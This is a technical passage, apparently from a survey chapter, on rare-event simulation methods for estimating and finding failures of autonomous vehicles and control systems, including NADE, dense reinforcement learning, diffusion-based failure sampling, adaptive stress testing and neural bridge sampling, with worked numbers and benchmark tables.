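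Most of the gain still comes from the proposal, as their simplest example shows. The slow model fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 3, and the fast model fails when it exceeds 2.8. If the tester samples from the nominal distribution restricted to values above 2.8, about 53% of the draws are true failures, all with the same weight. About 340 runs then give an estimate accurate to 10%, compared with about 280,000 for crude Monte Carlo. The control adds nothing here, because every draw is a failure of the fast model, so that model's weighted output is always the same. As Pham and Gorodetsky found, the control becomes useful only when the proposal is imperfect, which it always is on realistic problems.

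*Covariance-free Bi-fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis* (Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields, 2024) presents a related method for cases where β is hard to estimate because there are few runs of the high-fidelity model. The method sets β without requiring the covariance between the high- and low-fidelity models. It also includes a diagnostic, which needs no extra computation, that indicates when the low-fidelity model is not reducing the variance.

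With enough mathematical access to the system, a control can do more than remove a fixed share of the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the relative variance of the classical proposal, a Gaussian shifted to the dominating point, still grows as failures become rarer, roughly as the square root of log(1/μ). The paper approximates the boundary of the failure set near the dominating point by a quadratic surface, for which the failure probability has a known formula, and uses the importance sampling estimate for this approximate set as the control. As μ falls, failures concentrate around the dominating point, where the two sets nearly coincide, so the relative variance stays bounded, apart from a technical truncation that almost never takes effect. The experiments included a system with 4,000 random inputs and probabilities down to about 10⁻²⁰².

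The method needs gradients, a smooth failure boundary and a single dominating point. Gradients are unavailable if the system is a black box, and driving software that switches abruptly between modes would violate the smoothness condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of a single dominating point is hard to verify in high dimensions.

Adding a control variate to importance sampling can also reveal a missed failure mode if the control's mean is computed without using the proposal. In the earlier example, the system fails if X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −4, and the proposal is N(4,1). Suppose a faster model fails in the same scenarios. Its failure probability, computed separately from the nominal distribution, is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the weighted sample gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for both models. The mismatch shows that the proposal has missed some failures, and the control variate formula adds back the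 missing half. Pham and Gorodetsky's method instead estimates an unknown control mean with more draws from the proposal. Here that would also give 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the correction would be close to zero and the tester would not detect the second failure mode.

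## Changing only the critical moments of a scenario

When importance sampling changes the distribution of every random input, small mismatches multiply until a few runs have nearly all the weight. Some replacement methods keep importance sampling but leave most inputs at their nominal distributions. An unchanged input has the same density under the nominal and sampling distributions, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and doesn't affect the weight.

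If a scenario has 1,000 random choices and the tester changes how 3 of them are sampled, the likelihood ratio is a product of 3 factors instead of 1,000. If each of those 3 choices came from a Gaussian 10% too wide, the mismatch would multiply the mean squared weight by about 1.05, instead of the 4.4 million calculated earlier for 1,000 inputs. But the tester has to pick the right three. The other 997 are still left to chance, so the method saves runs only if a crash becomes reasonably likely once the three take unfavorable values.

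Driving seems to suit this approach, since about 91.5% of US road deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*).

### The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment

Feng and colleagues began with a simulated highway where traffic behaves like recorded human drivers. Every second, each surrounding car makes one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. The manoeuvre probabilities come from driving data collected in Michigan and form the nominal distribution. The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE) changes a few of these manoeuvres to challenge the vehicle under test.

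To choose which ones, the program needs a surrogate that predicts how the vehicle under test will respond. Feng and colleagues used two standard traffic formulas, one for following another car and one for changing lanes. At each timestep the program does the following:

1. For each manoeuvre u open to each nearby car, look up its natural probability P(u). Use the surrogate to estimate the challenge, which is the probability of a crash with the vehicle under test if the car makes that manoeuvre.
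2. Multiply the two numbers to get the criticality of the manoeuvre. Add up the criticalities of all the car's manoeuvres to get its total, C.
3. Find the car with the largest C. If C is above a threshold, which can be zero, the moment is critical. If not, draw every car's manoeuvre from its natural distribution.
4. At a critical moment, draw the selected car's manoeuvre from q(u) = εP(u) + (1−ε) · P(u) · challenge(u)/C. All other cars keep their natural distributions.
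5. Record the ratio P(u)/q(u). The weight of the whole run is the product of the recorded ratios.

For car following, Feng and colleagues calculated the challenge with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. The reward was 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so the learned value of a manoeuvre was its crash probability. The training took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

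Suppose a car's natural probability of cutting in is 1 in 1,000, and the surrogate predicts that no other manoeuvre could lead to a crash. With ε = 0.5, the car cuts in about half the time, and the ratio is 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If the car does anything else, the ratio is 2.

The term εP(u) is a defensive mixture, but it applies to each critical moment separately. Each ratio is at most 1/ε, but the weight of a run with l critical moments can reach (1/ε)^l. With ε = 0.1 and ten critical moments, the limit is ten billion, so the protection is useful only if critical moments are few. They were few in the highway tests, where the program altered about six manoeuvres per mile, or one and a half per 400-metre test. These made up less than 2% of the manoeuvres made by the nearest cars.

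Feng and colleagues prove that the variance of one run's output is the sum of two terms. The first depends on how far the proposal for the altered choices is from the ideal one, and doesn't grow with the number of unaltered choices. The second measures how much the outcome still depends on the unaltered choices. If the altered choices did not affect crashes, the second term would be at least as large as the variance of crude Monte Carlo. The proof assumes that the altered choices are independent of the unaltered ones, which is not true of drivers who react to one another.

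Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles and counted the runs needed for a 90% confidence interval within ±30% of the estimate. Changing only the critical moments reduced the number from 4.39 × 10⁷ to 8.74 × 10⁴ for a vehicle driven by traffic formulas, a factor of about 500, and from 1.41 × 10⁸ to 2.32 × 10⁴ for a vehicle trained by deep reinforcement learning, a factor of about 6,000. The weighted rates of five types of crash agreed with ordinary simulation to within the target precision. When they repeated the tests ten times with each of three values of ε, the second vehicle needed between 2,270 and 9,400 runs on average, so the factor of 6,000 is only a rough guide.

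### Dense reinforcement learning

In NADE, the tester fixes in advance how strongly to favour dangerous manoeuvres. Feng, Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network to set this strength for each situation (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, March 2023). A criticality measure still picks the car and the manoeuvre. The network outputs the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the car carries out the manoeuvre.

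The reward comes straight from the variance formula. A training run that ends without a crash earns 0, and a run that ends in a crash earns

−[p(x)/q(x)] · [p(x)/q_b(x)]

where q is the proposal that the network defines and q_b is the distribution that generated the run. Averaging over runs drawn from q_b cancels q_b and leaves minus the integral of p²/q over the failure set. That integral is the mean square E[Z²] of the importance sampling estimator, so a network that maximises the reward also minimises the variance.

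Because crashes are so rare, almost every run earns a reward of 0 and ordinary training makes little progress. The dense method keeps only the critical timesteps, those at which some manoeuvre by the surrounding cars would change the probability of a crash, and discards any run that has none. In practice, Feng and colleagues identified critical timesteps by estimating the probability of a crash over a short horizon, such as the next second. They then joined these timesteps together so that the reward passes directly from each one to the one before it. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the vehicle under test brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car moved across and caused the collision. The dense method skips the 28 non-critical timesteps in between.

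The discarded timesteps add only noise. A network that chooses manoeuvre a in state s with probability π(a|s) learns from a gradient, to which each timestep contributes

(value of a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

If every manoeuvre at a timestep has the same value v, that timestep contributes v · Σ ∇π(a|s) to the gradient on average. This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. Removing the timestep therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged but lowers the variance of the estimate. Feng and colleagues prove that the variance falls to at most ρ times its former value, where ρ is the fraction of timesteps that are critical. The proof relies on the same assumption about the squared gradient as Liu and Feng's theorem.

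In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the eight nearest cars to cause as many crashes as possible. The dense method discarded 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the timesteps, which, according to the theorem, would reduce the variance by a factor of about 140. Training on all the data stalled from the start, while training on only the critical timesteps raised the crash rate.

The training runs should not come from the network's own proposal. When Feng and colleagues generated them that way, the finished environment underestimated the true crash rate, even though the crash rate during training had risen sharply. The network gets no data on crashes caused by manoeuvres it never proposes. They therefore generated all training runs from a fixed distribution, in which the selected car made the dangerous manoeuvre with 1% probability and otherwise drove naturally.

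In simulation, the number of tests required on a two-lane highway fell from 1.9 × 10⁸ to 9.1 × 10⁴, a factor of about 2,100. Across seven highway set-ups, with runs from 400 metres to 25 km, the factor ranged from 940 to 2,300 and was lowest for the longest runs. It was about 2,400 on a model of a German roundabout. These factors exclude training, but Feng and colleagues reused one trained environment on a second vehicle and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests.

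The estimate for the two-lane highway was checked against 234 million ordinary simulations. At the measured rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, these would have contained about 37 crashes, so the reference value has a relative error of about 16%. If the estimate had missed a failure mode that accounted for a tenth of the failure probability, this comparison would probably not reveal it.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4 km highway loop and an urban course in Michigan. A simulator supplied virtual traffic that reacted to the real car. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 tests on the highway and 117 on the urban course. The team calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each course, so the speed-up was on the order of 100,000 times.

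This larger factor came from easier conditions. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic models for the track because the data-based models would still have required around 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests did not exercise its ability to detect them. Checking the result directly would have required 20 million laps, which was not feasible. A half-width of 30% after 156 tests implies a relative variance of about 5, but this figure is computed from the sample itself and cannot reveal failures that the sample missed. In the earlier example with two failure regions, the one-sided proposal gave a similar figure, 4.5, while missing half the failures.

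In the university's announcement, Michigan Engineering (2023) quoted Feng as expecting the method to help validate medical robots and aerospace systems as well. Several driving papers from 2025 and 2026 have instead developed the idea of a learned adversary to find failures or to train against them:

- *AuthSim* (2025) trains the surrounding cars with a reward based on safety regions around the vehicle. It reports slightly higher efficiency than NADE in generating critical scenarios, and much more realistic ones.
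- *Dynasto* (2026) trains one car to cause collisions, much as adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures, but with a reward that favours plausible crashes over those that result from absurd driving.
- *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains an attacker to choose when and how to disturb a driving policy, and uses the attacks at those few moments to make the policy more robust.

Likelihood ratios are still necessary for estimating a failure probability, but these uses don't need them because a developer can learn from a crash without knowing how often it would happen on the road.

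### Proposals that depend on the state

The formula for drawing manoeuvres in NADE approximates an exact result. Let h(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will go on to fail, which is also the perfect score for splitting. The ideal proposal multiplies the nominal probability of each random choice by h(next state)/h(current state). The likelihood ratio at that step is then h(current)/h(next), and over a whole failing run the ratios cancel in sequence:

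[h(s₀)/h(s₁)] · [h(s₁)/h(s₂)] · … · [h(s_last)/1] = h(s₀)

For a fixed starting state s₀, h(s₀) is the failure probability μ. Every run fails and has weight μ, no matter how many steps the proposal changes. A long product of ratios is therefore harmful only to the extent that errors in the ratios don't cancel. NADE uses the surrogate's estimate of the crash probability in place of h.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) did without the surrogate and learned h from the test runs. After each timestep, their algorithm updates its estimate of h and moves the proposal towards the ideal formula. A floor on the new probabilities keeps each step's ratio bounded. They give a proof that the estimate converges to the true value for finite numbers of states and actions. In a small grid world with a failure probability of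 about 0.004, their algorithm needed 552 runs on average, compared with 19,306 for crude Monte Carlo. For continuous states, they replaced the table of values with function approximators.

Delecki and colleagues (December 2024) learn the proposal directly. At each timestep, neural networks map the current state to the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the program draws the next disturbance. The weight is still a product over all timesteps, but the networks start out matching the nominal distribution and can stay close to it in states where a disturbance makes no difference.

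Training pursues the same goal as the cross-entropy method, which is to fit the proposal to a sample of failures. The algorithm gets that sample from a Markov chain instead of from weighted draws. It keeps a set of runs, and in each round it does the following:

1. Simulate a new run from the current proposal for each run in the set.
2. Replace the old run with the new one with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and old runs. For this step, a smooth curve in the score replaces the yes-or-no failure criterion, because otherwise nearly all new runs would have a weight of zero.
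3. Adjust the networks to make the disturbances in the current set more likely.

The final estimate uses every run simulated along the way, each with its own importance weight. Delecki and colleagues tested the method on four systems with 50,000 runs per estimate, repeated ten times. Crude Monte Carlo would find only one to three failures in that many runs. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the true value:

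| System | Failure probability | Random inputs per run | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

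The pendulum can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy proposal used the same distribution of disturbances in every state and converged on one direction, so its estimates were about half the true value, as in the earlier two-sided example. The state-dependent proposal pushed the pendulum whichever way it was already leaning, so a single Gaussian at each step was enough to reach both failure modes.

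In the crosswalk scenario, the proposal controlled a pedestrian's movements and the car's errors in perceiving them. It learned to slow the pedestrian down in front of the approaching car. The cross-entropy proposal was more spread out, which may explain why its estimates were about 22% too low.

In the aircraft test, an intruder could approach from above or below. The cross-entropy proposal sampled approaches from below more often, while the state-dependent one sampled both directions equally. The new method still had its highest average error, 18%, on this system.

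The F-16 starts in a dive with its wings tilted, and its controller must level them before pulling up. The state-dependent proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. No one had specified in advance that this moment was critical. This system also had the largest number of random inputs, so the result is good evidence that state-dependence helps prevent weight collapse.

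Each true value was estimated from ten million crude Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which gives a relative error of 7%, so the test cannot distinguish an error of 6% from none. The method has also not been shown to work at 10⁻⁸, where no such reference would exist. It learns only from runs that its own proposals generate, so it can miss a failure mode that those runs never approach. The networks also need everything that affects what happens next as input, which for a self-driving car may include internal data that the manufacturer does not share.

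### Moments the surrogate misses

Selecting moments with a surrogate works only if the surrogate correctly identifies when the real vehicle is in danger. If it wrongly classifies a moment as harmless, all the traffic keeps its natural distribution in that moment, so crashes that begin there occur no more often than in crude Monte Carlo.

Suppose the crash probability is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per test, and a quarter of it comes from moments that the surrogate rates as harmless. In 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing at least one of those crashes is about 1%. The other 99% of the time, the tester reports about 3 × 10⁻⁷ with a narrow confidence interval. If such a crash occurs, its weight is about 1, and the estimate jumps more than thirtyfold. Both errors are possible even though Feng and colleagues proved that NADE is unbiased.

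Yang, Bai and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024). They built NADE from a single surrogate that drove more cautiously than the vehicle under test, and used it in an overtaking scenario where another car may cut in. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the value from ordinary simulation. They attribute this to critical scenarios that the surrogate left out.

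Some failures have no critical moments. Suppose a robot's position error is the sum of 1,000 independent standard normal disturbances, and the robot fails if the sum exceeds 150. That threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability is about one in a million. Even shifting three of the disturbances up by five standard deviations each adds only 15 to the sum and raises the failure rate to about one in 100,000. Shifting all 1,000 disturbances by just 0.15 makes half the runs fail. The relative variance is then only about 5, because the product of the 1,000 likelihood ratios depends only on the sum.

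Altering only a few inputs is the wrong strategy for such a system. Sensor noise that enters at every timestep, as in the truck tests of Warner and colleagues, could cause failures of this kind. A state-dependent proposal could learn the small shift, but a program that alters inputs only at dangerous moments would start after most of the error had already built up by chance.

### Mixtures of surrogates

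A tester who doubts a surrogate can mix the proposals from several, as in the tests of sparse control variates. A situation is then sampled more often if any surrogate rates it as dangerous.

Yang and colleagues combined three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles, and tested three vehicles, one trained by reinforcement learning. When the surrogates had equal shares in the combination, the estimates for all three vehicles converged to the values from ordinary simulation, with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation needed.

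Mixing surrogates becomes less efficient as the number of critical moments grows. If only one of the three surrogates resembles the vehicle, its proposal has a share of one third at each moment. Over l moments, this can multiply the mean squared output by up to 3^l compared with using that surrogate alone, or 27 for three moments. Yang and colleagues therefore adjusted the shares to the vehicle under test. They ran it from states that were critical according to the surrogates, concentrated on manoeuvres where its learned crash probability differed most from the mixture's prediction, and refitted the shares by least squares. This raised the speed-up to between 43 and 46. It took 35,000 to 49,000 tests, compared with the millions needed for the estimate. For one vehicle, which was identical to a surrogate, the procedure gave that surrogate a share of 95%. Sparse control variates can then reduce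 the variance further.

The speed-ups are well below those reported for highway driving, though the scenarios differ. More importantly, the convergence proof requires the surrogates together to identify every state that is critical for the vehicle under test. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse set, but all of their surrogates were car-following formulas, which take the exact positions and speeds of the other cars as input. No mixture of such formulas would predict OpenPilot's crashes in direct sunlight, in which the software misestimated the position of the car ahead.

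## Generative models that learn to sample failures

Methods that change only the critical moments depend on a surrogate to pick those moments. A generative model can instead generate whole scenarios. Here it is a neural network that learns from failing or nearly failing scenarios to produce new ones like them. The aim is to sample from the nominal distribution restricted to the failure set, so that every failure mode appears in its right proportion. This restricted distribution is the ideal proposal q* of importance sampling.

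### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Engineers repairing a system need a set of failures to study, while a regulator needs the failure probability μ. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) distinguish falsification, the search for any failing scenario, from estimating μ. They argue that showing failures exist is trivial in an unstructured setting such as city driving, so their frequency matters more.

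Even a perfect failure sampler does not supply that frequency. If every draw fails, a tester who sees only the draws cannot tell whether μ is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹. The tester also needs the sampler's probability density. Because every draw from q* has weight μ, the density at one draw would be enough to compute μ. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input is 4 or more. At 4.2, the nominal density is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ and the density of q* is 1.86. Their ratio is the failure probability, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With an imperfect sampler, the tester has to average likelihood ratios over many draws or use an equivalent correction.

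This density is easier to compute for some generative models than for others. A normalizing flow passes a Gaussian draw through a series of invertible functions, and the density follows from how much those functions stretch or squeeze the space. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, adding a little randomness at each. Countless sequences of steps can produce the same scenario, so there is no simple formula for its total probability density.

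### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is an older way of finding failures, and the usual baseline for the newer ones. It treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which an agent chooses the disturbance at every timestep. In the version that Warner and colleagues used on the commercial truck software, the agent receives

- log p(a) for each disturbance a;
- nothing further if the run ends in a collision;
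- a penalty if it doesn't, made up of a fixed amount and a multiple of the smallest distance to the other vehicle.

If the disturbances are independent, the logarithms add up to log p(x) for the whole run. An optimal agent would therefore produce the single most likely failing scenario every time, which is the first dominating point of the classical recipe. If the system fails at X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −4, such an agent could always choose 4 and still earn the maximum reward. The objective is thus partly responsible for collapse onto one kind of failure, although the tester can add a reward for failures unlike earlier ones. The method does not estimate μ.

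### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to produce disturbances for a requested score, such as a given smallest distance between two cars. The threshold falls during training, much as in splitting:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the nominal distribution and run them. Set the threshold so that a fixed fraction of the batch, 30% or 50%, scores below it, but never go beyond the failure threshold.
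2. Train the diffusion model on pairs of disturbances and scores.
3. Generate a new batch from the model, requesting scores spread evenly between the current threshold and failure. Run these scenarios to find their true scores.
4. Lower the threshold using the new batch, add the batch to the data, and retrain on the more dangerous part of everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

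Giving the model the score as an input halved the number of rounds on a two-variable test problem, from eight to four.

The nominal distribution affects this loop only through the first batch. The model generates later batches, and no likelihood ratio corrects them, so if the model overrepresents one failure mode, the error can persist or grow.

Delecki and colleagues compared the method with adaptive stress testing and with a cross-entropy search over mixtures of two Gaussians. They ran all three on the two-variable problem, an inverted pendulum, a car at an intersection, a simulated lunar lander and the ground collision avoidance system of an F-16. To judge variety they collected 1,000 true failures of each system by crude Monte Carlo and measured coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated scenario close by. On the two systems with the most random inputs, the averages over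 five repetitions were:

| System | Measure | Diffusion | Cross-entropy | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander (400 inputs, μ = 5.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Draws that fail | 67% | 0% | 91% |
| | Coverage | 88% | none | 3% |
| F-16 (1,200 inputs, μ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) | Draws that fail | 69% | 42% | 41% |
| | Coverage | 98% | 34% | 0.2% |

The diffusion model's result on the lander is more impressive. The lander can drift off either side of its pad, and the model reproduced both failures using 100,000 simulations, the number given to each learned method. Crude Monte Carlo took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core, to produce the true failures. On the F-16, the diffusion model took 7.6 hours to train, compared with 0.7 hours for the cross-entropy search, though it was faster than stress testing.

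Coverage is a reasonable test of how varied the sampled failures are, but a weak test of whether they include every failure mode. If the samples miss a mode that makes up 1% of the true failures, coverage could fall by only one percentage point. Measuring coverage also requires true failures to compare with, which a tester of a new system doesn't have.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern for sensor noise that leads to collisions. Up to 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to failures. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from the two extremes and far too many from a rare mode in the middle.

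Delecki and colleagues do not estimate μ with their model, and the failure probabilities they list come from crude Monte Carlo. A correction does exist in principle. The probability of each noise-adding step is known, and so is that of each noise-removing step, so a tester can weight a whole path instead of its end point:

weight = p(x) · (probability of adding the noise along this path, starting from x) / (probability that the model follows this path)

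These weights average to μ if safe scenarios count as zero and the model can generate every possible failure. But each weight is a product over every input and every denoising step, and there may be hundreds of steps. The weights could easily collapse onto a few scenarios, as in ordinary importance sampling with many inputs.

### Tilting a diffusion model towards failure

In the method above, the diffusion model learns to produce failures directly. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, instead train it once on ordinary behaviour and steer it afterwards. The model learns the joint distribution p_θ(x, y) of inputs x and the resulting system traces y from random examples, and then stays fixed. A second network learns a score S(x, y) that should be higher for more dangerous cases. The search draws from

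p_θ(x, y) · exp(βS(x, y)) / Z

where β sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the total probability one. This is the exponential tilting of the classical theory with a learned score in the exponent. In practice, the program nudges each denoising step in the direction that raises S. It generates several candidates, picks one with a preference for high scores, and runs only that one in the real simulator. If it doesn't fail, the result helps to retrain S.

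Khandait and colleagues work out when the tilt helps. Let π be the failure probability under the learned model, and let M_F and M_S be the averages of exp(βS) over failing and safe cases. After tilting, the failure probability is

πM_F / (πM_F + (1−π)M_S)

which exceeds π exactly when M_F is greater than M_S. If every failure scores at least m above every safe case, the result is at least 1/(1 + ((1−π)/π)·exp(−βm)). For π = 10⁻⁶, a tilt with βm of about 14 is then enough to make half the draws fail. No real score is likely to separate the cases so cleanly, but a weaker condition, that failures tend to rank above safe cases, still guarantees some improvement.

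On standard benchmarks for an automatic gearbox, the rival method FReaK found a violation of every requirement in all ten runs, usually within nine simulations. DiffTilt never found a violation for three of the ten requirements. Two of those concerned gear changes, where many different inputs produce the same score, so the score cannot rank them and its gradient vanishes. On a platoon of five cars with a requirement on every gap, both methods always found a violation, and DiffTilt needed 10 to 18 simulations compared with 110 for FReaK. On another platoon requirement, DiffTilt succeeded in at most three of ten runs.

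These counts leave out the 4,000 examples that trained the diffusion model. If each example took one simulator run, a tester would need about forty searches like the most favourable one to save as many runs as the training used. In a third test, with a tractor and trailer, DiffTilt succeeded in every run, but "failure" there meant that the vehicle reached its parking goal, so the test is closer to route planning than to safety testing.

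DiffTilt does not give a failure probability. It stops at the first failure, and undoing the tilt would recover only the probability under the learned model. Khandait and colleagues say that this model need not represent the real system faithfully. That is reasonable for a search, but it means the model can't be used in place of p.

### The commercial truck

Until July 2026, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling had been tested only on simple or academic driving systems. Warner and colleagues tried both on the Torc Robotics truck software that had no collisions in 2,000 crude Monte Carlo runs. At each timestep, they added new Gaussian noise to the position the software received for the vehicle cutting in. The standard deviation along the road was one metre plus 2% of the distance, and across the road it was 0.2 metres plus 0.6% of the distance.

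In the same test, the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula common in academic studies, crashed in 40.1% of crude Monte Carlo runs. At that rate, a tester finds a failure every two or three runs without any special method, so a method's success on this model is weak evidence that it can find the failures of a good driver.

Each method had 1,000 training runs and then 300 evaluation runs:

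| | Stress testing | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in training | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Training time | 8 h 56 min | 12 h 57 min |
| Collisions in evaluation | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision in evaluation | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability of the noise | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Stress testing was by far the more efficient way to produce a collision. It also tolerated small changes to the scenario. The trained agent caused a collision in all 100 runs when Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in five metres closer, and again in all 100 when they moved it five metres further away. But the failures were very similar, with nearly the same pattern of sideways noise throughout. An analysis of 300 failures found three clusters that differed mainly in the noise along the road. Warner and colleagues call the average noise pattern of each cluster an "eigenfailure". These patterns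 are useful for diagnosis because they reproduced collisions in every scenario tested. They also contained a rightward shift that the crash did not require, which Warner and colleagues attribute to a known weakness of reinforcement learning.

The likelihoods in the last row are more troubling, because the two average natural logarithms differ by about 1,380. The noise in a typical stress-testing collision therefore has a density lower by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰. Some of that gap may reflect different run lengths, since the log-likelihood is summed only up to the collision. Even so, most of the stress-testing collisions probably needed noise that would never occur under the specification. The agent's choices have a known density, so a tester could weight these runs to estimate μ, but the estimate would almost certainly be near zero.

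The diffusion model's collisions were about as likely as ordinary crude Monte Carlo runs. This is a good sign, but likelihood is a coarse check when there are many inputs. With 1,000 standard normal inputs, the log-density of an ordinary run varies with a standard deviation of about 22, while moving one input five standard deviations from its mean lowers the log-density by only 12.5. A failure that needs a one-in-a-million disturbance at one moment would therefore have a log-density within the ordinary range.

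Warner and colleagues also describe the diffusion failures as more diverse. The evidence for this is weak, because the evaluation produced only nine collisions and the cluster analysis used only stress-testing failures. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as planner failures, and another ten runs were near misses. The failure rate was low compared with the 67% or more in the academic tests, possibly because the truck's simulator allowed only 1,000 training runs, a hundredth of what the lander had.

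The study settles one doubt about the earlier work by showing that both methods can find collisions in a commercial planner that the tester treats as a black box, within a budget at which crude Monte Carlo finds none. It does not establish how often the truck would crash, because the 3.1% and 94.6% are failure rates under the learned samplers. The only information about μ itself is still the bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻³ from the 2,000 crude runs. Nobody knows which failure modes either method missed, as there are no true failures to compare with. The noise affected only one vehicle's position, and Warner and colleagues do not examine the gap between simulation and reality.

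### Neural bridge sampling

Neural bridge sampling was designed to produce the probability as well as the failures. Like splitting, it moves a population of scenarios towards failure in stages, but it replaces the hard levels with a penalty that gradually grows. If a system fails when its score f(x) is at most γ, stage k uses the function

ρ_k(x) = p(x) · exp(−β_k · max(f(x) − γ, 0))

Failing scenarios keep their full nominal density, and safe ones lose more of it the further they are from failure. At β = 0 this is the nominal distribution, and as β grows it approaches p restricted to the failure set. The area under ρ_k, written Z_k and called its normalizing constant, meanwhile shrinks from 1 towards μ. So μ is a product of ratios:

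μ = (Z₁/Z₀) · (Z₂/Z₁) · … · (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of the last population that fails)

The algorithm chooses each β so that the next ratio is roughly a fixed fraction. It resamples the population in favour of dangerous scenarios, then moves each one with a Markov chain that uses the gradient of the score as well as that of p. To estimate a ratio, it uses the populations on both sides of the step:

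Z_k/Z_{k−1} = (average of √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) over population k−1) / (average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) over population k)

Both averages have the same integral of √(ρ_{k−1}ρ_k) in the numerator, so it cancels and leaves the ratio. This "bridge" between the two distributions is accurate when they overlap well.

The method uses neural networks called normalizing flows to increase the overlap between neighbouring stages. At each stage, a flow learns to map the current population to a standard Gaussian. An invertible map does not change the normalizing constants, so the algorithm can warp the distributions of neighbouring stages to nearly the same shape before comparing them. Training the flows requires no simulations, but the warped comparison does. With 1,000 scenarios, six stages and ten moves per stage, it would raise the total from 61,000 simulator runs to 73,000.

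Sinha and colleagues tested the method with 50,000 to 100,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the relative error over ten trials, as the square root of their mean squared error:

| System | Inputs | μ | Crude Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge, no warping | Bridge with warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test problem | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
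| Rocket landing, design 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing car, driver A | 24 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing car, driver B | 24 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

A formal proof showed that the hill-climbing controller always succeeds from a standing start. When Sinha and colleagues added a very small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. Splitting did worse than crude Monte Carlo because copied scenarios move poorly within the thin, curved region where failures occur. Adding warping solved this problem.

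In the racing test, both drivers were neural networks that steer from images. Their average rewards were nearly equal, at 903 and 899, but their rates of very bad laps differed by a factor of about 2.6. The reference values came from only two million crude Monte Carlo runs, which produced about 19 failures for the better driver. Sinha and colleagues therefore reported only the variance, so these two rows would not show whether an estimate was consistently too low.

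In their theory, the computation required grows with the square of log(1/μ) instead of with 1/μ. The theory assumes large populations and Markov chains that have run long enough to spread through each distribution. A population that has lost a failure mode violates the second assumption. The method also needs the gradient of the score. This gradient was unavailable for the racing car because of a rendering engine, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a surrogate to supply it. A score with jumps or flat stretches would cause the same trouble as in splitting.

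### The cold start and infinite variance

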